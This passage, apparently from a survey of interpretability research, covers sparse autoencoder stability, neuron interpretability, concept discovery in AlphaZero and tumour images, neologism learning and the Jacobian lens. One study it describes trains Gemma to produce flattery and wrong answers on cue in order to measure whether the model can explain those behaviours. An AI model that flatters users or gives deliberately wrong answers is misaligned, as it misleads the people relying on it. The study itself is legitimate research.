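| Top-K | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

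The most stable type of SAE gives the least accurate reconstructions, so choosing an SAE for its stability alone would be a mistake. More training improves stability, but the unstable share in the top-K SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A good reconstruction is not evidence of reproducible features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was nearly as good with only 5 million tokens. But in one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those from the larger run, and 29% did with 50 million tokens.

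Peng, Kleinberg and Garg report more favourable results. They prove that, under idealised conditions and with suitable sparsity, an SAE too small to hold every concept still recovers the most common ones, so these should persist as the SAE grows. They tested this on two embedding models, with SAEs of up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and matching rules differ, but they are hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary. SAEs seem able to recover the common concepts, but the rarer ones they find depend much more on the training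 run.

### Absorption and the wrong sparsity

The same error can also appear in every run. Absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one is on, follows from the training objective. Suppose that all jazz texts contain music and jazz in the proportion 1 to 2, as in the example above. The activation (2.2, 1.6) can then be represented by music at 1 and jazz at 2, or by a single feature along (0.81, 0.59) at strength 2.72. The single feature is sparser by either measure, so training will favour a dictionary in which the music feature is off whenever the text is about jazz. A researcher who trained the SAE again would probably get the same result and might take it as confirmation.

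*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested whether features for the first letters of words had split in Google's SAEs for its Gemma models. It compared probes restricted to one SAE feature with probes allowed two. For "L", the second feature improved the probe considerably, so one feature did not cover the concept, while for "N" it made little difference. Larger and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption.

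Limiting the number of active features too strictly seems to cause much of this. In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's SAE with 512 features, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of cases beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In their SAE with 2,048 features, these figures fell to 24% and 34% because new features for "ab" and "ap" were active instead. The general feature was active more often again in much larger SAEs, which also allowed more active features. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared.

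Allowing too many active features seems to cause other problems, since dictionaries A and B tie at K = 2. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as K increased. The right K depends on how many concepts a typical input contains, which researchers don't know in advance.

### Concepts of the wrong shape

An SAE can also miss a concept because of how the network arranges it. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which explains the work behind *Projecting Assumptions*, describes the arrangement that each type of SAE relies on.

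In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large animals at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A feature with a cut-off at 2.5 can be active for large animals only, and one with a negative weight and a cut-off at 1.5 can be active for small animals only, but no feature of this kind can be active for medium animals only. In a top-K SAE, features compete, so each is active over a wedge of the space, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. Top-K SAEs do badly when some concepts need one dimension and others need many, because K is fixed.

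Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each feature responds to how close the activation is to a learned point, so a point at 2 would pick out the medium animals, and the number of active features can vary. On artificial data, SpaDE found a concept that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could not isolate. In an image model, it found separate features for the neck, paws, eyes, ears and snout of a breed of spaniel. But SpaDE also makes an assumption about the activations. Its feature strengths always add up to 1, so it describes every activation as a weighted average of a few learned points. The researchers doubt that any one design is best for all networks.

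Curved concepts make the choice of dictionary even more ambiguous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, ages, temperatures and colours along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so these shapes affect its behaviour.

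An SAE can describe a circle of weekdays in two ways. A small group of features can span the plane that contains the circle, with the same group active for every day. Or the features can tile the circle, so that one covers Monday and Tuesday, another covers Wednesday, and so on. Real SAEs mix the two, with many redundant features of varying specificity. This could explain part of the instability between runs, since a circle can be tiled in many equally good ways. It could also explain why steering with a single feature often fails, since pushing the activation in a straight line moves it off the curve.

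Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features that are active together, or that exclude each other, more often than they would by chance. They could reconstruct the original shapes in artificial data from such groups. They consider the method unreliable on real models, because many features respond to several things, but they still consider it the best one available.

### Maps that are too flexible

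If concepts can be curved, researchers may want to read them with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, without limits on these maps, one can align a network with almost any algorithm so that every intervention gives the result the algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose a toy network receives two digits, p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs whether they are equal. At a middle layer, its activation is a single number: 0 for the input (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1), 2 for (1, 0) and 3 for (1, 1). Later layers output "equal" for 0 and 3. One hypothesis is that the middle layer stores p and q, and the later layers compare them. Another is that the network has already compared them by the middle layer, which stores p and the answer.

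Each hypothesis comes with a table that translates the four activations into its own two variables. In one test of the second hypothesis, the activation is 1, which translates as "p = 0, different". Changing "different" to "equal" and translating back gives the activation 0, and the network then answers "equal", as predicted. Every other intervention of this kind also gives the predicted answer, and the first hypothesis passes all of its own tests too. These tests can't distinguish the two hypotheses because the comparison can be built into the translation table.

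Allowing only linear maps would exclude both hypotheses, because a cut-off at 1.5 recovers p from the activation but no single cut-off recovers q or the answer. But this rule would also exclude the circle of weekdays, which seems to be real. Successful interventions are therefore evidence for a concept only relative to some limit on which maps are allowed, and researchers should set that limit before they see the results.

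### Whether neurons are the natural units

The problem would be much smaller if the network's own neurons were the right units. Each transformer layer contains many neurons, each of which computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons, unlike the directions in an SAE's dictionary, are fixed by the network itself.

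Researchers had mostly stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find such examples, argued in an essay that they had been misinterpreted. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks this neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons and blames flaws in its architecture and weak research tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

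He also argues that many apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but warns that this number depends on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job.

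*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and the model uses only some of these for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero made the model only 2.9% worse at predicting text. AI agents also described what each neuron does. Given such a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because few random passages come close to fitting the description.

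Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than at what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens, which scores words by how strongly a vector pushes the model towards producing them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

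The words "at once" matter because a neuron that contributed one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would pass this test, although nobody could describe it with a single concept. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so knowing what each neuron does is only part of an explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that using neurons to steer models works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

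The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of interpreting each one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each neuron had a clear description.

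According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts's description fits the essay better than the later studies, which include interventions and numerical predictions. Hilton's objection is compatible with all of the later studies' results, because researchers can know what most neurons do without knowing how they produce an answer together. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. If they matter a lot, researchers still face the identifiability problem, because they have to choose which combinations to treat as concepts.

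### Agreement that would count as recovery

Without a known list of a network's concepts, researchers have to rely on agreement between attempts to find them. Agreement between training runs is easiest to check, but the runs have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public collection for Gemma 2 had started from the same random seed, which probably explains why another team found such good matches between neighbouring layers.

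A network with random weights is a useful control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found that parts of its brain predicted the emotional situations shown. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features on an untrained GPT-2 could still score highly, but few of these features reappeared in other runs, so testing stability revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

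Agreement between methods with different assumptions is stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one method, because absorption can recur in every run. If a ReLU SAE, SpaDE and a group of neurons all pick out the same inputs, the concept is unlikely to be a product of the geometry that any one method assumes. For a curved concept, researchers should compare the regions that groups of features cover, since two methods' individual features may differ even when both methods are right.

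Researchers can use interventions to choose between the remaining candidates only where they predict different behaviour. In the jazz example, switching off the jazz feature leaves music at strength 1 in one dictionary and 2.2 in the other. If the model's answers to general questions about music depend on that strength, the better dictionary is the one whose intervention leaves those answers unchanged. If both interventions affect all of the model's behaviour in the same way, researchers have recovered when the concept is present and what it does, but its exact direction is chosen by convention.

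## Concepts that have no human name: vision models and chess

When researchers recover a concept from a network that doesn't use language, such as an image classifier or a chess program, they have to show the concept through examples. If no existing word fits the examples, they can coin one. They also need a different test, such as whether a person who has studied the examples can apply the concept to new cases.

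### Concepts as groups of image patches

Kim and colleagues' TCAV needs a person to supply pictures of each concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this step with a method called ACE. ACE takes about 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and segments each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's normal input size, runs it through the network and records the activation at a late layer. It then uses a clustering algorithm to group segments with similar activations, and discards those that fit their group badly. Each group is a candidate concept, and its TCAV score measures how important it is for the class.

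The researchers applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes that a widely used network recognises. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, probably because 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. When they removed the five most important concepts from images the network had classified correctly, it misclassified over 80% of those images.

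Thirty people then looked for the odd one out among six image segments. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for groups that humans had labelled by hand. They agreed much less on what to call the groups. When they described a group in one word, on average only 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym.

Clustering puts each segment in a single group. Matrix factorisation, which *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes as the other main approach, allows a segment to contain several concepts in different amounts. Suppose three image segments have the activations (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). A factorisation with the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 3) represents the third segment as the sum of the two, while clustering would put it with one of the others or in a group of its own.

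Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used factorisation to find out why a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked to them like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The method can also split a concept into more specific ones and map where each appears in an image (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025).

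People supplied the names "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at the patches. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) automated this step for CLIP, a pair of networks that give an image and its caption similar vectors. Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on the image network and named each feature after the word whose vector was closest to the feature's direction, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. Every feature gets a name this way, even if the closest word fits badly. In a user study, the images that activated a feature had less in common when the feature's direction was further from the vector for its name. Rao and colleagues suggest that people cannot interpret some of these concepts.

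### A new name for a pattern in tumours

People can learn to recognise a pattern that a machine has picked out. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a system to predict patients' survival from microscope images of colorectal tumours (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, 2021). Standard clinical information, such as how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the system's risk scores. They then sorted small patches of the images into 200 clusters. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's images explained 73% of the variation in the scores in one group of patients and 80% in another.

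The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat. The team named it the "tumor-adipose feature", and annotators could identify it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. In the more recent group of patients, this feature alone predicted five-year survival about as well as the whole system, with an AUC of 0.682 compared with 0.686.

The clusters came from a separate network for comparing images, so these results don't show that the survival network represents the feature. The pattern may not have been new, since *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* reports substantial overlap with one that pathologists had observed themselves. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* notes that such clusters can mix several patterns, and no precise definition would fit every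 patch in a mixed cluster.

### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the program moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that humans lack.

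They picture human knowledge as a set H and the machine's as a set M. Most interpretability research studies the overlap. They wanted to find the part of M outside H, written M − H. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier program for the game of Go, and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators. They define M − H to include new ways of combining familiar ideas as well.

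They assume that a concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, and look for the sparsest v that satisfies a set of constraints:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the concept constraints.

A static concept is present in a single position, such as whether a player still has a bishop. Given labelled positions, the concept vector v must satisfy the constraints v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every activation z⁺ with the concept and every z⁻ without it. The researchers used static concepts only to check the method. On new positions, vectors from layer 19 satisfied the constraints 99% of the time for chess pieces and 92% for strategic themes. Pushing activations along the vectors for strategic themes helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on those themes, so the method can find directions that the network uses.

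A dynamic concept appears over a sequence of moves, and finding one requires no labels because the search supplies the contrast. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the line AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same point in a line it rejects. The constraints are

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality if a plan works by preventing something. They also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which makes a meaningless solution less likely.

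Suppose the preferred line has the activations (3, 2) and then (4, 1), and the rejected line has (1, 1) and then (2, 2). As written, the constraints would allow v = (0, 0), so we require a margin of 1. The differences between the lines are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the sparsest solution is v = (0.5, 0). This solution gives no weight to the second number, which is higher in the preferred line at one step and lower at the other.

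Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept, so most of the evidence has to come from the later filters. Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers per position, and one search typically yields far fewer constraints, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them.

### Teaching another program, and comparing games

To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each candidate vector, they collected other positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same constraints. They call these positions prototypes.

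The researchers then tested whether a weaker program could learn the concept from its prototypes. As the student, they used the latest version from AlphaZero's training that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

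Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. Teachability is a stricter test than a probe's accuracy because the concept has to improve play in positions the student has not seen. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. But training on prototypes also improved the student's moves in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what the student learned from the prototypes was general chess skill.

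A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is

‖v − best fit from human games‖² − ‖v − best fit from AlphaZero's games‖².

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), and let the main direction be (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. The best fit leaves an error of 0.64 for human games and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

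This filter measures whether a concept is typical of AlphaZero's games, which is not quite the same as whether humans know it. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely play it because it is risky under time pressure.

### Four grandmasters

The remaining concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach them to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it.

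The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports the number of puzzles solved.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint gives the same percentages except for the fourth player's final score, which it lists as 44%, a figure that would be consistent with 16 puzzles. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

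Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, and eight gains, three ties and two losses should give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant at that minimum, but the estimate is much less precise than reported. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

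One concept shows how hard these ideas are to name. In the first puzzle, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn near its own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues concede that what these examples have in common may not be clear. Yet the player who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles afterward, up from none of four before.

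### A concept or a style

The study had no control group, so something other than the concepts could have caused the gains. The researchers split the puzzles at random between the two tests, but with only four per concept in each test, the second set could well have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned that these puzzles reward surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with top players because they look for such moves all the time.

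The players could also have learned AlphaZero's general style. Compared with humans, AlphaZero gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who noticed this in a dozen solutions would choose AlphaZero's moves more often, whichever concept a puzzle was meant to test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players improved by learning from AlphaGo's unconventional play, and they did not need concept vectors.

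I think the study shows that elite players can learn something from positions chosen this way, but not that they learned 13 separate concepts. A better experiment would give some players solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the researchers did with the AI student. It would also test players on concepts they had not studied. If they had learned only AlphaZero's style, they would improve about as much on those concepts as on the ones they had studied.

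The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether a machine's concept is present in new examples. The annotators who identified the tumor-adipose feature passed a test like this. The grandmasters only had to find good moves, so nobody knows whether they could have sorted new positions by concept.

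Later work hasn't settled the matter. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, compared good and bad lines of play in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He found some readable features, including one for rook threats, but picked these examples by hand. A probe on the features could barely tell positions in good lines from those in bad ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.58, and guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. Another chess network plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but much worse in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, so concepts from such networks may depend on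 familiar positions.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin words for such concepts. If researchers call a feature "sentiment", they may assume it matches the human idea, while a new word reminds them that it may differ.

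Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may exist for a concept that has no name, but argue that people could not easily reuse it or combine it with other words. They also accept that someone can have a word for a concept without understanding it. A new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would be shorter than a description, but a player would learn nothing from it without the puzzles.

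A language model can itself learn the new word. Each word in its vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues add a word, place it in prompts such as "Give me a … answer", and train only the new word's embedding to raise the probability of answers with the concept relative to answers without it.

The researchers used this method to study which answers Google's Gemma model rates highly. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and they trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". In one example, a request for a recipe got an effusive answer with "extremely" and a refusal with "extremely not". The difference in scores is small, but it suggests how a person might learn a model's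 standard by using a word for it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask whether a model can explain a word it has learned this way. They taught Gemma-3-4B seven words, each from 2,100 examples of a behaviour such as flattery or giving wrong answers. They then asked it for synonyms and for longer descriptions, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the descriptions into an instruction. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured

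(result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour).

A score of 100% means that Gemma showed the behaviour as strongly as the training examples did.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
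| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe those words. But Gemma's answers to the questions may have demonstrated the behaviour as well as described it, and Gemini could have copied the demonstration. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

Some explanations worked without making sense to people. For a new word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma offered the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, and someone judging explanations by how plausible they sounded would have rejected it.

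These experiments began with behaviours that people had already named. The training shows only that some input can produce each behaviour, not that Gemma already represented it as a single concept. The closest case to an unfamiliar concept was a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. It is still unknown whether a person could learn to recognise these answers, because the experiment tested only Gemma's ability to produce them.

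## The Jacobian lens: which part of an activation can be put into words

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma new words for concepts, but a model already has words for many of its concepts, including some that it is using without mentioning them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a way to find these concepts called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Most of the activation corresponds to no such words, and that part is the natural place to look for concepts that the model uses but cannot state.

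### From an activation to a list of words

If we change one number in the residual stream, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. For a tiny change, the effects are proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the table of the ratios of effect to change, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers.

The Jacobian differs from text to text, because the later layers respond differently in each. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

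J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) over all texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t in the layer of interest, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer vector at position t′. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the fixed matrix that turns the final layer into a score for every token, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In effect, J replaces all the remaining layers. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

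Each token also has its own direction, v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's row in W. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small change to the activation along v raises the token's score more, on average across contexts, than a change of the same length in any other direction.

The lens averages effects across contexts, so it measures whether an activation generally makes the model more likely to say a word, rather than whether it does so in the current context. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and we measure how much increasing each by 1 raises the model's score for "spider" in three contexts. The effects are 2 and 3 in the first context, and 1 and −3 in the second. In the third, where the user has asked how many legs the animal has, both are 0. The average is (1, 0). The lens therefore gives an activation of (3, 0) a score of 3 for "spider"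 even in the third context, where the activation doesn't raise the model's score for the word. It gives an activation of (0, 3) a score of 0, although that activation would raise the model's score for "spider" by 9 in the first context.

The second number shows what the lens can miss. In Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the strength with which J responds to a direction is a product of three factors:

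response = a × ρ_position × ρ_context.

The first factor, a, is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later positions and across contexts. In the toy example, the second number's effects average 2 in size, compared with 1 for the first, but they cancel across contexts, so ρ_context is 0. The lens can therefore miss a concept that strongly influences a model's output if the direction of that influence depends on the context.

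### Older lenses

The logit lens, which researchers have used since 2020, applies W directly to an intermediate activation. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which is a reasonable assumption in late layers but a poor one in earlier layers. On a prompt that required Claude to identify Mars and then recall its colour, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it returned fragments such as "vah".

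The tuned lens replaces J with a linear map trained to predict the model's final output. On the same prompt, it gave "red" from about a third of the way through the network and largely skipped the intermediate step. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that a trained map learns whatever usually follows from an activation, including results that later layers have not yet computed. He says a tiny change to the activation is too small to trigger that later computation, so the Jacobian mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

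Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each involving a known intermediate concept that was left unspoken. The J-lens found this concept most often in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, as one would expect of a method meant to find unspoken concepts.

### The J-space

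A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so a large enough mixture of lens vectors could reproduce nearly any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few lens vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and allow only positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations that these combinations can produce. To split an activation, they search for the combination that comes closest to it. That combination is the J-space part, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

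For example, suppose the lens vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8), and we may use only one at a time. The closest we can get to the activation (1, 3) is (1, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 3). The J-space part accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space part explains at most 10% of the variance in any layer.

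The readouts make sense only in the middle of the network. On a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 100 (the last), they are mostly noise before layer 38, and after layer 92 they just give the next word. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged Jacobian is too crude to read them.

### Reports, injected thoughts and silent reasoning

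In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When the researchers swapped its direction for that of "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the lens vectors are by definition directions that affect which words the model says.

A better test compares the J-space part of a concept with the rest of it. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same length and used each to replace the concept Claude had chosen with another.

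| What the researchers swapped | New concept among Claude's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values, the last figure fell to zero, so even the small effect of the rest came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. The rescaling made the J-space part about four times as strong, relative to the rest, as it is in the original vector. The result therefore compares the two kinds of direction at equal strength, not their contributions in normal operation. The J-space's small share of variance is unremarkable, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little variance or arbitrarily much.

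The researchers also tested whether Claude can report an injected concept that it is not already about to say. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it noticed. Claude named the injected concept in most trials, and the injection did not make it say "lightning" earlier in its answer. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked nearly as well as the lens vectors, while the remaining parts produced few reports even at several times the strength. This shows that the report depends mainly on the J-space part of the activation. By the standard of Singh and colleagues, it doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, since a report can depend on an injected vector without any representation of "my own state".

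Reasoning is a harder test for the lens, because its definition doesn't require a model to reason with directions for words. The spider question is one of 50 two-step problems in which Claude must infer an unmentioned concept to answer. Swapping this concept for another changed the top answer to the one that fits the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Planning seems to work similarly. When Claude was about to end a line of verse with "coming fight", swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it.

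Claude seems to use the intermediate concept, such as "spider", before it has worked out the answer, "8". Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, and found that the concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. They made this comparison because the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step.

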